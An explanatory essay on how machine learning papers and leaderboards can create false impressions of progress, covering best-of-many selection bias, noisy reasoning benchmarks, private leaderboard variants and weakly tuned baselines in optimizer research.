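# False impressions of progress in machine learning, and how to judge a breakthrough claimed in one paper

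## What it means for a paper to claim progress

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers publish tens of thousands of machine learning papers a year, and a large share of them claim that a new method does better than the old ones. Many of these claims are right, but others lead readers to believe in an advance that never took place, often without anybody having lied.

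The usual evidence of progress is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which funded much early AI research and then had trouble telling what the research had achieved. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, set a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in a single summer. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted benchmarking to guard against empty claims. It would state a concrete problem, publish the data for building a model, and measure performance on data the model had not seen.

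*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the argument that most empirical papers now make. Researchers train a model that uses their idea and compare its score on a test set with that of a baseline, meaning an existing method. If the new score is higher, they count the idea as a contribution. They also assume, usually without testing it, that the idea will help with real problems that resemble the benchmark.

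### From an idea to a headline

Suppose Mara, a doctoral student, writes programs that name the bird in a photograph. The benchmark in her area has 5,000 test photographs, and a program's score is the share of birds it names correctly. Her baseline is the best existing method, which scores 80.0%. Her idea is to have the program process each photograph twice, once whole and once zoomed in on the bird's head.

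Before training, Mara has to choose the hyperparameters. These are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the program adjusts itself after each batch of examples. She tunes them by trying forty combinations on photographs outside the test set and keeping the best one. Training also involves chance, because the program starts from random numbers and goes through the photographs in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and changing it changes the score. With five seeds Mara gets 81.1, 81.9, 80.8, 82.0 and 81.2, an average of 81.4%. Conferences encourage this kind of repetition. In 2024, for example, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked authors whether they had reported error bars over repeated runs. For the baseline, Mara copies the 80.0% from the original paper. Her table has two rows, one for the baseline and one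 for her own program, which scores 1.4 points higher, a difference of 70 photographs.

The deadline is two days away, so she skips the ablation. An ablation removes one part of a method and keeps everything else the same, to see how much that part contributes. Here it would mean running the same program with the same amount of tuning but without the zoom.

Mara posts the paper online as a preprint, before any other expert has vetted it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places to publish, and its template prints "Preprint. Work in progress." at the foot of such a version. In peer review, which comes next, a conference sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same area, who judge whether to accept it. In 2026 NeurIPS told its reviewers to consider, among other things, whether the claims are well supported and whether the work handles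 a difficult task better than earlier work did. Reviewers mostly judge from the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments. The conference accepts Mara's paper. Her university issues a press release about a program that "studies birds the way experts do", and a newspaper prints the headline "AI now identifies birds as well as ornithologists".

A year later, another student runs the missing ablation and finds that the program averages 81.2% without the zoom. So 1.2 of the 1.4 points came without Mara's idea, most likely from the tuning. The zoom adds at most 0.2 points, much less than the spread between Mara's own seeds.

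### Four claims in one table of results

Mara reported her numbers honestly, but the headline is wrong. Readers can draw four different claims from her two-row table, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In Mara's case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Score:** the authors obtained this number | The program gets 81.4% on the bird benchmark | Code and data, and a rerun with new seeds |
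| **Cause:** the new method produced the gain | The zoom added 1.4 points | An ablation, and a baseline with equal tuning |
| **Reach:** the gain holds at other sizes and on other tasks | The zoom also helps larger programs, and helps with insects | Tests at those sizes and on those tasks |
| **Field:** the field has moved forward | People can now do something with bird photographs that they could not do before | A gain over the best methods of the day that lasts when other people use it |

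Readers have a false impression of progress when they believe a claim lower in this table on evidence that supports only a higher one. Mara's readers, for example, believed the other claims too, although her evidence supports only the claim about the score.

The order is not strict, though. A field can advance on a result even if the researchers who produced it were wrong about its cause, as happened in 2025. That June, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a very small network from Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore. They presented its design as brain-inspired, with a slow module that plans and a fast one that works out details. HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and online discussion of it drew millions of views. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran its own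 tests and published the results as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025).

HRM's score held up reasonably well, at 32% on a hidden set of puzzles. ARC Prize called the drop from the public puzzles "on the high side of normal variation" and noted that a model fitted too closely to those puzzles might have fallen to 10% or lower. The claim about what caused the score held up much less well. When the testers replaced the two-module design with an ordinary transformer of the same size (the standard network design behind today's language models), the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, even though HRM used more computation. A refinement loop, in which the program feeds its draft answer back in and revises it, had a much larger effect, but the original paper had described it in little detail. Allowing one revision during training added 13 points,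 and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. HRM's reach was also limited. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and it can attempt only puzzles whose identifying codes it met in training.

HRM was still useful to later work. Later in 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's repeated refinement but uses a single network about a quarter of the size. TRM reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave it the top paper award for the year. There was again a question about what caused the results. The technical note *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes 10.75 points of TRM's score to a voting procedure, in which the model produces 1,000 answers per puzzle from altered copies of it and the most common answer is chosen.

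### Internal and external validity

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluation in various parts of machine learning, and sorted the failures into two groups. The grouping depends on the difference between a *learning problem*, which is one dataset plus one scoring rule, and a *task*, which is an abstract aim such as "classify images". A benchmark is a learning problem that researchers treat as a sign of progress on a task.

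Internal validity is the soundness of a comparison within one learning problem. It fails if, for example, the baseline is weak or two groups compute the score differently. In machine translation, the usual automatic score, BLEU, can change by as much as 1.8 points depending on how researchers prepare the text, and many papers do not report how they did this. On one translation dataset, the top two systems were 0.14 points apart. A paper with this sort of problem has not established its score or what caused it.

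External validity is the extent to which a result on one learning problem carries over to other problems and to the task itself. Residual networks, a design that allows much deeper networks, beat an earlier design both on ImageNet, a large image collection, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. But models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not reliably better at reading chest X-rays. Liao and colleagues examined a random sample of 103 benchmark papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. The right number depends on the subject, as they say, but for many papers it must be largely an assumption that the results carry over.

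The vocabulary varies between disciplines. In the social-science scheme that *Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* applies to the field, "internal validity" refers only to the question of cause. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* separates results reproducibility, where a new implementation gives similar numbers, from inferential reproducibility, where the conclusion survives a change in the experimental set-up. Mara's result would be reproducible in the first sense but not the second.

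Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A (M ∧ A → I), and that a bolder inference needs more assumptions. Their main example is ImageNet. Researchers had reused its test images for years, so Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set in 2019 by the same procedure and scored well-known models on it. The models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore supported claims about which model was better, but not claims such as "this model labels nine in ten images correctly", even for very similar images.

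Benchmark rankings can be more reliable than critics of benchmarks tend to allow. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks mainly produce rankings, and that absolute scores don't carry over to other datasets. In 2024 Hardt and a co-author, Salaudeen, presented ImageNot, a dataset the size of ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They retrained the important model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. These models learn from huge scrapes of the internet, so nobody can be sure how much material like the test was in each one's training data. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the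 comparison can also change the order of the strong ones.

### Where the worry came from

Complaints about standards in AI research go back at least to 1976, but the current debate took shape in 2018, when D. Sculley and colleagues presented a short position paper, *Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor*, at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They argued that empirical results had advanced extraordinarily fast and that empirical rigour had perhaps not kept up. They gave examples where they believed the lack of rigour had slowed progress, and discussed the incentives behind it. The title borrows a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, when researchers select the best of many results, that result tends to overstate the truth.

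In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four habits they believed were spreading. One is presenting speculation as explanation. For example, the inventors of batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network and makes training easier, said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift". They never specified how to measure that shift, and some later work suggested that the explanation was wrong. By then other authors were repeating it as "well-known".

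Another habit is failing to find out where a gain came from, which is Mara's mistake. Gábor Melis and colleagues retested a series of published improvements in language modelling, tuning all the competing designs equally well. The plain LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. A third habit is using mathematics to impress, for which Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness". Their example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training networks. It included a theorem about convex problems, which are simpler than those the paper was mostly about, and the proof later turned out to be wrong.

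The last complaint in "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" is about misleading language. One example is a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The term "dermatologist-level" turns a test score into a claim about medical practice. The program made few errors on test images of the same kind as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to cope with whatever cases patients bring.

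This list supports only limited conclusions. Batch normalization and Adam both worked, so the faults were in what the papers said about them, not in the methods themselves. Lipton and Steinhardt picked their examples by hand from their own papers and those of researchers they admired, to spare junior colleagues. Their essay therefore shows that good researchers do these things, but not how often. They did not claim to give a balanced picture, and they thought standards of reproducibility had risen a good deal in ten years.

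Conferences have since taken up part of the criticism. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that authors must submit with every paper. The 2026 version includes questions on whether the claims match the results in scope, how the authors chose hyperparameters, and what their error bars measure. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, so the checklist informs readers but doesn't guarantee much. Correcting papers after publication has been harder. The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) complained that there was no official route for doing so, and that whole fields can "putter around under the illusion of progress" in the meantime. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS added a trial track for studies that try to reproduce published claims.

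Some early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's essay doubted that stricter habits were worthwhile. They pointed to the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that beat its rivals on ImageNet by about ten percentage points and set off the deep learning boom. The paper combined several techniques and included no ablations, and several of the techniques later proved unnecessary. By the standard of the table above, it showed a score but left the cause unclear, and the field still moved forward. Lipton and Steinhardt agreed that when a result was that large and experiments were that expensive, it was perhaps not worth waiting for the ablations. But they replied that in many cases the missing work is a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing.

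## How reporting the best of many results inflates a gain

Mara, the student with the bird program, reported the average of her five seeds, 81.4%. If she had reported only her best seed, 82.0%, her gain over the baseline would have grown from 1.4 points to 2.0 with no change to the program. This is the simplest form of the winner's curse. We can calculate its size with elementary probability, and on small tests it can be larger than the gains that papers report.

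### A score is ability plus noise

Suppose a method has a true ability μ, meaning the score it would average over an endless series of runs. Each single run then gives

score = μ + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation σ, a measure of how far single runs typically stray from the average. A researcher who runs the method once and reports the result will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but will be right on average.

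When a researcher runs a method k times and keeps the highest score, that score tends to overstate the method's true ability, μ. The highest score is at or below some value v only if all k scores are. If one run scores at or below v with probability F(v), then k independent runs all do so with probability F(v)^k. One run has an even chance of scoring at or below μ, so ten runs all do so with probability (1/2)^10, about one in a thousand, and the best of ten almost always overstates the method.

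If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), the best score will on average be μ + c_k σ, where c_k depends only on the number of runs. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general integral, which for the largest of k draws becomes

c_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. A table from the University of Washington lists the answers for small samples, including 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the inflation grows like this:

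| Runs | c_k | Average excess of the best score, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points |

So if a method's true score is 30% and someone runs it ten times, the best run will score 37.7% on average. Compared with an equally good baseline run once, that looks like a gain of nearly 8 points. The first few extra runs cause most of the inflation, and going from ten runs to fifty adds less than going from one to five. Mara's seeds fit the formula too. Their standard deviation is 0.52, and her best seed lay 0.6 above her average, which matches 1.16 × 0.52.

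In practice, the candidates are rarely equally good. Suppose their true abilities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ. The best observed score is then on average c_k √(τ² + σ²) above the candidates' mean, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With ten candidates and τ and σ both at 5 points, the winner scores on average 10.9 points above the mean but is only about 5.4 points better than the average candidate. Choosing the top scorer is sensible, but its score is about 5.4 points too high.

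### Why two methods can swap places

Tuning also picks the best of many results. Mara tuned on validation data, a set of photographs separate from the test set, so any luck that helped the winning setting there did not carry over to her test score.

The number of settings tried still affects which method looks better, even when both methods get the same number. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that authors report the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one they used. If V is the score from one randomly chosen setting, the expected best of n settings is

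E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n),

where the sum runs over all possible scores v. The bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly v, by the same reasoning as before. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the whole curve costs no extra computing.

Two such curves can cross. For example, a steady method's settings might average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a more sensitive method's settings 67% with a standard deviation of 3. After n trials, their expected best scores are 70 + c_n and 67 + 3c_n. The steady method leads while c_n is below 1.5, which holds for up to nine trials. From ten trials on, the sensitive method leads because its rare good settings score higher than the steady method's best.

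Dodge and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did beyond that. They also revisited a study comparing two ways to use ELMo, an early language model, within other programs. The study had found it better to leave ELMo fixed than to train it further on the task. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion for budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than two hours it was better not to use ELMo at all. A claim that one method beats another is therefore incomplete without the budget. Yet none of the fifty papers they drew at random from a 2018 language-processing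 conference reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommended.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula's estimate is too low on average. It treats the n trials as draws with replacement from the recorded ones, so the same trial can come up twice, leaving fewer than n different trials. They instead average the best score over every possible group of n different recorded trials. In one simulation with 25 recorded trials, the original estimate put a simple network ahead of an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was truly better.

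### Noise in tests of mathematical reasoning

Early in 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, along with smaller models trained on R1's output. Other groups soon announced large gains in mathematics from further training of small models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much noise there was in these reported gains.

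They first tested nine models. Six had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts): DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B and five models derived from it (DeepScaleR, II-Thought and three versions of OpenRS). The other three, R1-Distill-7B, S1.1 and OpenThinker, had 7 billion. The tests were AIME'24, with 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, AMC'23, with 40 questions from another, and MATH500, with 500 questions. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

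A language model generates text partly at random, so even a fully trained model scores differently from one run to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with 20 seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two short tests. Their later results suggest that the lower end is more typical. Over ten seeds on AIME'24, the small models derived from R1-Distill had standard deviations of about 3 to 8 points. The example of ten runs with a standard deviation of 5 is therefore realistic. A group that published the best of ten such runs would gain almost 8 points from luck, on average.

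Other choices also changed the scores. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely words, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a related setting, shifted it by up to 8. The same OpenRS model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Switching the evaluation software didn't change R1-Distill-1.5B's score of 26.6%, but lowered S1.1's from 22.2% to 17.7%. A low limit on answer length or a prompt in the wrong format also lowered scores.

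No standard governed these choices. Some of the original papers reported a single run, others averaged 64 runs, and their temperatures differed too. The study doesn't establish that any group picked its settings to make its model look better. But researchers can skew results without intending to, as Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *The worst of both worlds*, which compares machine learning with psychology. Psychologists who can choose among several reasonable analyses after seeing the results tend to favour the ones that support their hypothesis, often without noticing. Hullman and colleagues see similar freedom in how machine learning researchers prepare data and report experiments.

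Hochlehnert and colleagues then reran a larger group of models on six benchmarks under one procedure, with each model's best settings. They used ten seeds on the short tests and three on the others. They included AIME'25, the following year's competition. Some of the averages, in per cent, were:

| Model | Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
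| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | Starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | Starting model | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| s1.1 | Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0 | 21.0 |
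| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The makers of OpenRS had reported that this method produced gains of 10 to 15% over R1-Distill, but the rerun found no statistically significant gain. Among the descendants of R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues credited only DeepScaleR with a robust improvement across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On MATH500, for example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76 and 80%, but the instruction-trained version that Qwen's makers had released scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, clearly beating its instruction-trained counterpart on most tests.

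Gains from supervised fine-tuning, here meaning further training on a stronger model's worked solutions, held up better. Every model trained this way beat the model it started from on both AIME tests, often by a wide margin.

Almost every model scored lower on the newer test, AIME'25, than on AIME'24. This includes the starting models, so a drop by itself may only mean that the questions were harder. It is more informative to compare each model's gain over its starting model. LIMR's gain of 10 points on AIME'24 became a loss of about 1 on AIME'25, while OpenThinker's gain stayed close to 18 points. When a gain vanishes on new questions, researchers have probably fitted the method to the old ones, either because they repeatedly selected the best results or because the questions had leaked into the training data.

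The study is somewhat too severe. It counts STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, although STILL-3 averaged 6 points higher than R1-Distill on AIME'24. Single runs vary by about 5 points, but averages of ten runs vary much less, and the standard error of this difference is only about 2.3 points. The gain on those 30 questions is therefore probably real, but the gain on AIME'25 was only 1.7 points. The results also come from small public models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in larger models with more computing power.

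### Choosing among private entries on a leaderboard

A company can select its best result just as a researcher can, but on a larger scale. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone type a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed chatbots. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into ratings. A chatbot rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. By 2025 the site's ranking strongly influenced the press and the industry.

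In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million contests and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

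They argue that if a company tests N variants and publishes only the one with the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average. The ranking method assumes an unbiased sample of each model's contests, and publishing only the best result violates that assumption. A weaker family of models with many privately tested variants can therefore rank above a stronger family with a single entry.

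*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less clear about the size of the effect. It puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing twenty at about 50 in another. By the formula μ + c_k σ, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The operators' own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed luck in the votes with true differences between variants. They argue that helping a company find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

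Singh and colleagues had also run a test on the site itself, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The operators replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a gap of 17 points is indeed ordinary noise. But reporting only the best of many entries turns such noise into an apparent gain. The intervals reached about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11. At that noise level, the best of 27 identical entries would come out about 21 points too high. With 3,000 votes per model the noise is smaller, and the operators' figure of 11 points is plausible. Luck alone therefore seems to have added some 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several rivals but far less than 100.

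New votes after a model's release dilute this luck, as the operators pointed out, but the scores of the variants that a company withdrew stay hidden. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first replies in 2025 avoided this point, and that the site was rewarding companies for gaming it. New votes also do not remove any advantage a model gets from suiting the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how well each version pleases the site's users, but it is weak evidence of any other difference.

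Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. The operators have only partly done so. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants and receive the results in private. If a company then releases a model it tested this way, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

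### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to run more seeds and report the average. Averaging m runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m, so ten runs reduce it from 5 points to 1.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. Averaging reduces the inflation from selection but doesn't remove it, and the best of ten such averages is still about 2.4 points too high. More seeds also don't show how a model would do on other questions, since even a thousand runs on AIME'24 would only measure precisely how it does on the same 30 problems.

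An ordinary confidence interval around the best of many scores is centred on an inflated value. A 95% interval should miss the true value one time in twenty, but it misses more than one time in five around the best of ten equally good runs, and about seven times in ten around the best of fifty. Standard resampling methods don't solve the problem. When Tang and colleagues used one to put 95% intervals around expected best scores, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 trials. Wider intervals can allow for the number of attempts if the authors disclose it.

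Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the winning method on one set of questions and scoring it once on a fresh set, so that the luck that made it win doesn't inflate the reported score. But new questions take effort to write, a new test may be harder than the old one, and the questions stop being fresh as soon as other groups start using them to choose methods.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, offer a correction for cases where fresh questions are scarce. They deal with searches for the best prompt, in which a program tries many instructions for the same language model and keeps whichever scores highest. Their method, SIREN, begins after the search has ended and the researchers have fixed a shortlist. It then uses a separate pool of questions and works as follows:

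1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score the shortlisted prompts on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Compute the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten times in their experiments, and average the results.
5. Compute a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions, taking into account that each question affects both the choice of prompts and their scores.

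They tested this on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, two search programs and four budgets, 176 combinations in all. Scoring the top prompt on the same questions that selected it overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search program. SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of the reference value. It also correctly showed whether the tuned prompts beat the default one in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the top prompt's score.

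These figures make the correction look better than it is, because the reference value was the performance of SIREN's own weighted mix of prompts. A prompt that scored 10 percentage points higher than another received only about 11% more weight, so the reference was close to the plain average of the shortlist. Much of the apparent inflation is therefore the gap between the best prompt and an average one. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with how the prompts it would deploy performed on fresh data. The typical errors were then 0.22 points for the simple winner and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 cases. Picking the winner did little harm with a short list and a large enough pool of questions.

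SIREN's better-supported contribution is its confidence interval, which accounts for the selection step. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value in 94 to 96% of cases with the mild weighting, but in only about 90% when the single top scorer was always chosen. The guarantee holds only if the shortlist stays fixed. It does not cover researchers who look at the results, write new prompts and return to the same questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave that kind of open-ended search to future work.

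## How weak baselines make new methods look better

A reported gain is the difference between the new method's score and the baseline's. Picking the best of many results makes the new method's score too high, but a gain can also appear because the baseline's score is too low. This probably happened to Mara, the student who tuned her bird program but copied the baseline's score from an older paper.

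In general,

reported gain = true gain + baseline's shortfall − new method's shortfall,

where a method's shortfall is the difference between the score it would get with the best settings and the score in the paper. In Mara's case, the baseline's shortfall probably accounted for 1.2 of the 1.4 points.

Researchers work hard to get good results from their own method and have much less reason to do so for the method they hope to beat. They may run the baseline on default settings, compare the two methods at only one small size, or stop training before the baseline has caught up. When the baseline is the model that the new method starts from, they may report too low a score for it, as happened in some 2025 papers on training with random rewards. Conversely, someone who tunes the old method carefully and the new one carelessly can miss a real gain. Research on optimizers for language models probably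 contains examples of both errors.

### Claims of training twice as fast

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how bad its predictions are, and the optimizer is the rule that adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. Most developers have used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). Pretraining usually costs more than any other stage, so a faster optimizer would save a lot of money.

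*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten new optimizers whose inventors claimed faster training than with AdamW. The claimed speedup was 2 times for eight of them, 1.4 times for one and 3 times for another. Yet hardly any large developer had switched from AdamW.

Many of these papers took their AdamW settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. When the Stanford group tuned only the learning rate, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore be enough to make a new method look twice as fast. For one of the group's own small models, the best learning rate was 0.008, about thirteen times the GPT-3 value.

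Tuning matters so much because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in speed. Loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computing, so a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in computing about 1/α times as large. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that some estimates of α are as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in computing, so a baseline with a loss 2% too high could by itself produce an apparent speedup of 1.4 times.

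### The Stanford study

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2022 Chinchilla study had found this amount to be the best use of a fixed computing budget.

Trying every combination of settings would have cost far too much, so they tuned in three phases:

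1. In six settings with up to 520 million parameters, they varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. AdamW alone had eight hyperparameters to tune.
2. In six more settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had changed with the size of the model or the amount of data.
3. For each of these hyperparameters, they fitted the formula h = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. They used it to predict good values for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

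To check the third phase, they ran a full search for AdamW at the largest size. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They reported this check only for AdamW, a limitation that became important in the later dispute about Muon.

They measured speed in tokens. For each model size they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of data, and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer:

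speedup = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the new optimizer used.

If an optimizer reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon, for example, keeps a running average of recent gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. The singular value decomposition of this average is UΣVᵀ. Muon bases its adjustment on approximately UVᵀ, leaving out Σ so that a few strong directions don't dominate the step. Matrix methods were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters, while the other methods averaged less than 1.2 times.

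At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times. The models trained with AdamW and Muon also scored about the same on ten benchmarks, averaging 67.2% and 67.0%. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

SOAP's inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and the 1.4-times speedup they claimed came closest to what the Stanford group measured. The inventors of another optimizer, Sophia, had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their baseline was still weak. Their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

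Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because the one that is ahead partway through may finish behind. Researchers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times during this phase. Some settings also give fast progress at first and then level off. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

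### Disagreements between careful studies

Around the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and ranked the optimizers differently. AdEMAMix and MARS, which are not matrix methods, clearly performed best on models with 720 million parameters. The Stanford group had not tested AdEMAMix, but found that Muon beat MARS.

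Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas the Stanford group used at least 400,000. Small batches make the adjustments noisy, and AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise. The choice of batch size probably depended on hardware, since larger batches suit larger clusters of chips.

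This explanation can't account for the result at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute that result to learning rates carried over from smaller models. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from one side of the dispute and rest on what Wen and colleagues call an initial investigation.

Semenov and colleagues also questioned the SOAP result, although its baseline was one of the better-tuned ones. When they repeated one of the SOAP inventors' comparisons with stronger weight decay, no extra term in the loss, and a learning rate that fell to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, AdamW beat SOAP.

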